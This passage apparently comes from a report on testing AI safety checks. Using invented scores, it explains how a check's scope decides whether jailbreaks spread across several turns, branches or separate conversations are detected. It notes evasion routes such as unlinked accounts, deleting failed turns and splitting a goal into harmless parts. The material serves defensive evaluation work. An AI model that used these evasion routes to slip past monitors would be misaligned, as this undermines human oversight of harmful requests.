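An example with invented numbers shows why a check's scope matters. Suppose a check gives each message a risk score, adds up the scores within its scope, and raises an alarm at 1.0. An attacker sends five messages that score 0.3 each. The total never exceeds 0.3 if the check covers one message at a time, but if it covers the whole conversation, the total reaches 1.2 at the fourth message and triggers the alarm. If the attacker puts two messages in one conversation and three in another, the totals are 0.6 and 0.9, and only a check that links the conversations will raise the alarm.

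Testing the one-turn check on a million more messages wouldn't help, because the check can't catch an attack that is visible only across several messages.

A wider scope has drawbacks. In the same example, a harmless conversation of ten messages that score 0.1 each also sets off the alarm, so a session-level check needs testing on long ordinary conversations. A check on linked sessions can only catch an attack spread across several conversations if it recognises that they belong together, which an attacker can make difficult by using unconnected accounts.

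Li and colleagues point out that a check with a wider scope need not respond more slowly, because it can update its estimate after every message. They recommend reporting when the harmful goal first becomes identifiable. An alarm at the fourth message can prevent a violation at the fifth, but not one at the third.

The target model usually has access to only one conversation, so safety training can teach it to recognise an attack that builds up over several turns, but not one split across conversations. It may have even less to go on if the attacker can delete failed turns from the record, as in *Reject, Remember, Retry*.

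Attacks that branch, like TAP, create a similar problem. Each branch can look ordinary, and a check can detect the pattern of repeated attempts only by comparing branches. The same is true when an attacker splits a harmful goal into harmless-looking parts, sends each part to a separate conversation and combines the answers. Li and colleagues reach these conclusions by analysing how the attacks work. Their experiments covered only attacks within a single conversation, so it is still unknown how well linked checks perform in practice.

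A test supports conclusions only about the kinds of attack it includes. In GPT-Red's injection tests, the attacker can usually change one tool response or a small set of files, so the results for GPT-5.6 apply to attacks within those limits. OpenAI's August jailbreak test follows a whole conversation, so it can support claims about one session. As OpenAI describes them, neither test includes attacks that divide a goal between sessions.
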